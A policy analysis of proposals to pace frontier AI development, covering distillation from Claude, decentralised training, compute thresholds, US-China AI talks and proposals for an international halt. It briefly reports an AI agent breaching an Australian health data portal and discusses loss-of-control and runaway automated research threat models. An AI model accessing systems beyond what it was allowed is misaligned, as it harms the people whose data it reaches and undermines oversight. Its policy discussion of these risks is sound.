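A foreign lab can partly make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers are especially useful when they show the stronger model's reasoning, because the lab's model then learns the method as well as the result.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might also reach. A lab therefore has to notice that many accounts are behaving alike, and it may block honest customers by mistake.

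Zhou reports that Anthropic disclosed further industrial-scale distillation attempts in October and introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences make distillation harder, but anyone with access to a model can still save its answers. Identity checks would help here, as they do with rented chips, and labs could share the patterns they detect. The antitrust risk should be low if they exchange only technical details.

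The government has done less, and as of October it had no comprehensive policy on distillation. One would be hard to write because developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and researchers use the technique openly. The open-weights letter asks lawmakers not to treat distillation itself as misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through narrower laws. A workable rule would probably punish fraudulent accounts and large-scale breaches of a lab's terms, not the training method. A Chinese lab might ignore an American judgment, so the penalty would have to limit its access to something it needs, such as chips or cloud services.

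The effect of pacing on distillation would depend on the form of the rule. If American labs trained weaker models, others would have less to copy. An age limit on research models could instead give foreign labs an advantage. An American lab would have to wait nine months before using its newest model for AI research, while a foreign lab could buy access and use it for that purpose on the first day. The government would need to restrict foreign access during those months or accept that the rule would slow American labs most.

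### A dispersed group

Volunteers and small companies can pool hardware in many places to train one model. In this decentralised training, each site trains alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough.

Decentralised training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s on three continents. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 the Templar project presented Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much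 as Covenant-72B. But Epoch also found in late 2025 that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, far faster than frontier runs.

Cloud providers can check group members who rent their chips, and platforms can refuse to host the finished model. Neither measure works against a group that owns its hardware and keeps its weights private. INTELLECT-1's 112 chips were also far below the threshold in the November rule. Volunteer projects advertise for members, so officials can usually find the organisers of today's largest ones. A few companies that quietly shared their clusters would be harder to notice.

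#### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A small group becomes more of a concern as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take this much after t years:

10^26 ÷ r^t

The table shows the results for two rates. The last column is based on the assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second for a whole year.

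| When | Yearly fall | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 10^26 | About 7,900 |
| After one year | Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | About 2,600 |
| After two years | Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 880 |
| After one year | Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 1,300 |
| After two years | Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 220 |

Within a year at either rate, a developer could reach the same capability with a run below 10^26 FLOP, so a law that covered only larger runs would miss it. After two years at the faster rate, the developer would need fewer than a third of the chips that trigger the November rule.

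The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold yearly fall is a little beyond the fast end. But the estimate covered only the first stage of training, and distillation and later training could make the true fall faster. However, Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains appear only at large scale, so the compute small developers need may fall much more slowly than the average.

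Officials could lower the compute threshold each year, but it would soon cover many more developers. Epoch had counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A threshold based on test results would not weaken in the same way. It would make sense to use a compute threshold to choose which training runs to examine, and tests to decide which models need limits.

### Do non-participants make pacing futile?

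Other developers' progress depends partly on the leading American labs, even if those developers can rent chips, copy models and train with less compute every year. Limits on American labs may therefore do more than change who builds dangerous AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted completely. That implies Chinese labs would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed.

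Nobody has tested this estimate, and the group that made it favours pacing. Chinese labs also invent their own methods, and developers elsewhere have adopted training techniques that DeepSeek published. Chinese labs' dependence would probably shrink during a long slowdown, as Chinese chipmakers improved and Chinese models became able to do more of the research. The reply therefore supports a slowdown of about a year much better than one of five years.

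The comparison with racing has to account for theft. The AI Futures Project points out that American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so an American breakthrough might reach China almost immediately. If labs improved their security while they slowed down, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, but none of the chip rules requires labs to use the time that way.

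The futility argument also applies to some dangers more than others. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever trained it, so one small group outside the rules could undo much of the benefit of restraint. Runaway automated research requires a developer to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas on large clusters. Limits on the leaders, together with chip controls, would therefore do more against that danger, which worried the July signatories most.

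The AI Futures Project would let American labs speed up again if China were about to overtake them. Officials would have to anticipate this, but CAISI has published evaluations only of Chinese models that were already released.

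## Could a US-led effort become international?

If China accepted limits too, U.S. officials wouldn't have to guess when Chinese labs were about to overtake American ones. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI and to tell each other about serious incidents. Nothing they have announced since would slow development in either country.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

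Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that by September officials from the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

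Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' written statements, which are nearly identical. Officials' accounts of what the leaders agreed in person, in September and at their next meeting in November, differed more.

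| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Human control, after the November meeting | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control |

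The incident channel had no start date when the White House announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that neither side had defined which incidents would justify using it or what information to share.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what kinds of incidents might be reported. Paul Triolo of Albright Stonebridge expects one trigger to be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. The other side would learn most about whether a lab was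 losing control of its models from research accidents, but these would be the hardest to admit because a report could reveal what the lab was working on.

A channel between two countries would also leave out all the others. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, and the September agreement would not have required either of the two countries to warn Australia.

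### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

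Beijing was more cautious. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but neither government has explained what counts as a major one or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

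Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was surprising because he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. He gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

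UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but in early December it was still unclear whether the round had happened. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January. If it breaks down, the AI talks could collapse too, because the same officials lead the talks on trade and AI.

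None of these commitments concerns pacing. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue Bessent described includes no commitment to slow AI development. The exchange on testing comes closest, because two countries that wanted to limit models above some capability level would need to measure capabilities the same way. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could delay a release, but they would not by themselves limit training or internal research.

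### Should domestic rules come first?

Supporters of pacing disagree about whether the United States should wait for China. In the AI Futures Project's proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In its August post on domestic rules, however, the group suggests that it may be better to start at home and expand from there.

The group hopes China would follow because China also wants AI development to be safe. The two countries might then have similar rules without a treaty, and could negotiate one later. If China did not follow, American regulators would still gain experience that would help if relations improved. The United States could also adjust a risk ceiling in response to what China did. It would set the ceiling at a level it could maintain alone, lower it if China adopted similar rules, and raise it if China sped up.

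Triolo's comments on the incident channel support this order. He says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on which incidents to share with each other. Similarly, a government that can't count its own labs' research chips could hardly promise another country to limit them.

There are two good reasons to seek an international agreement before the United States slows down on its own. First, if it has already slowed down, it has less to offer China in return for doing the same. American officials could threaten to speed up again, but labs that had cut their research would need time to rebuild it. Second, a country acting alone may not gain enough time. The AI Futures Project itself thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and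 perhaps decades.

Negotiations and domestic rules can proceed together, so the choice between them is partly a false one. How long a slowdown needs to last matters more. A year might be enough to secure the labs against theft and improve the monitoring of agents. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would consider that too short, because they think learning to build advanced AI safely could take decades.

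### How much time does the American lead allow?

The figure of about a year is the AI Futures Project's estimate of what the US lead would be if Chinese labs had no new American work to copy. It puts the present lead at four to eight months. Other estimates of the present lead are similar. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models gave six and eight months. Epoch AI calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The CAISI and Epoch AI estimates cover only released models. China is much further behind in chips. Bessent said it is "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's chip policy at the time.

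It might seem that American labs could stretch the year by slowing down gently instead of stopping. Suppose the lead is six months and both countries now advance at the same speed. If a halt would let China catch up in 12 months, Chinese labs must then be moving at half their present speed. If American labs slowed to half speed instead, Chinese labs would have some new work to copy, so assume they would move at three-quarters speed. The gap would shrink by a quarter of a month each month:

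6 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months

In those 24 months American labs would make 12 months' worth of progress, so they would be delayed by 12 months, just as they would be by a halt. On these assumptions, a gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not postpone dangerous capabilities any further before China catches up. A longer delay would require Chinese labs to slow down more, either by agreement or because they could copy less.

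### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's design for a longer delay. It requires both the United States and China to join, and the group would like other countries to take part too. Its limits broadly resemble the group's domestic proposals, but governments would have years to develop the harder ones, such as a ceiling on risk. They would also refit data centres for inference only.

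The plan's most unusual feature is "total research transparency", which would make all AI research public. This would make secret projects easier to detect, let more people join the debate about safety, and, like the group's rule on published safety research, give companies less reason to work on capabilities. The United States would also give up many of the secrets behind its lead. The group therefore considers transparency less desirable if America does it alone than as part of a deal, though this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

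A country that left the agreement could accelerate its capability research very quickly. If it had been using 5 percent of its compute for that research, it could increase the amount up to twentyfold by switching over all its chips. If its stock of chips had also grown tenfold during the agreement, the increase could be up to 200-fold. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause an extremely fast jump in capabilities once the agreement collapsed.

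Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips, so neither could expect to leave and race ahead. The threat would discourage a planned exit, but a false alarm could lead one side to attack, and a country with enough hidden chips might think it could survive an exchange of attacks. Even without an attack, a country that left would take with it everything the others had published.

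### The Off Switch

In May 2025, more than a year before the employees signed their July request, Barnett and Scher proposed something close to it. They define an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want one, because the ability to monitor and restrict frontier AI would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

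They favour using it eventually. Their Halt would be a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without risking catastrophe. It goes further than Plan A, which would let development continue within limits. The agenda leaves open how international a halt has to be, and how soon. Under a more specific draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence and track AI chips to check that members complied.

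Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three alternatives and rate the danger of each. "Lock-in" here means that harmful conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
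| States slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. The low rating for the risk of war is especially doubtful, because it seems to assume that the major powers join willingly. If China or the United States refused, or left after a few years, the remaining members would have to let it race ahead, compete with it or try to stop it by force. Some would probably threaten sabotage, a scenario that Barnett and Scher rate as having a high risk of war. Leaving would be less dangerous if the Halt had also stopped countries from accumulating advanced chips, because the country that left could not restart at full speed.

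### Would China accept American leadership?

The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that, at the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted new curbs. In 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. China is therefore willing to discuss international rules, but it wants to help write them. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI. A strict pacing agreement might restrict those models.

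Chip controls are a larger obstacle. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI with its rules on advanced chips and remote access to computing power, according to 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. An agreement that slowed both countries equally and kept those controls would preserve the American lead. Beijing would have little reason to sign unless it feared the technology more than second place, or received something in return, such as chips or access to research. Chris McGuire, the former US export control official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the September agreement may already be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on.

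### Europe, Britain and the United Nations

The European Union has powers over model providers that the US government lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also include models trained with less compute, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, if it judges them capable enough.

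These powers would help enforce an agreement on companies that sell in Europe. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it would do little about automated research inside a lab in California or Beijing.

Europe is unlikely to leave the design of an agreement to Washington. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China and the Netherlands jointly backed a UN role in governing military AI. The Dutch foreign minister also rejected a US bill that would tighten restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, saying that his country should decide its own export controls. An agreement to limit the world's supply of the most advanced chips would need Dutch help, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them.

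Britain could contribute testing expertise. Its AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, and the two have already tested a Chinese model together. The institute can't block a release or compel a company to submit a model, but an agreement could pay it to run the same tests on every member's models. China might object to using such a close American ally as a neutral tester. The United States has led cooperation on testing before. In 2024 it convened an international network of AI safety institutes whose founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China.

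The UN has the widest membership, but the US government has opposed giving it control over AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose duties on all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Because the United States and China can each veto a resolution, the council could not impose a deal on either of them, but it could extend a deal between them to other countries.
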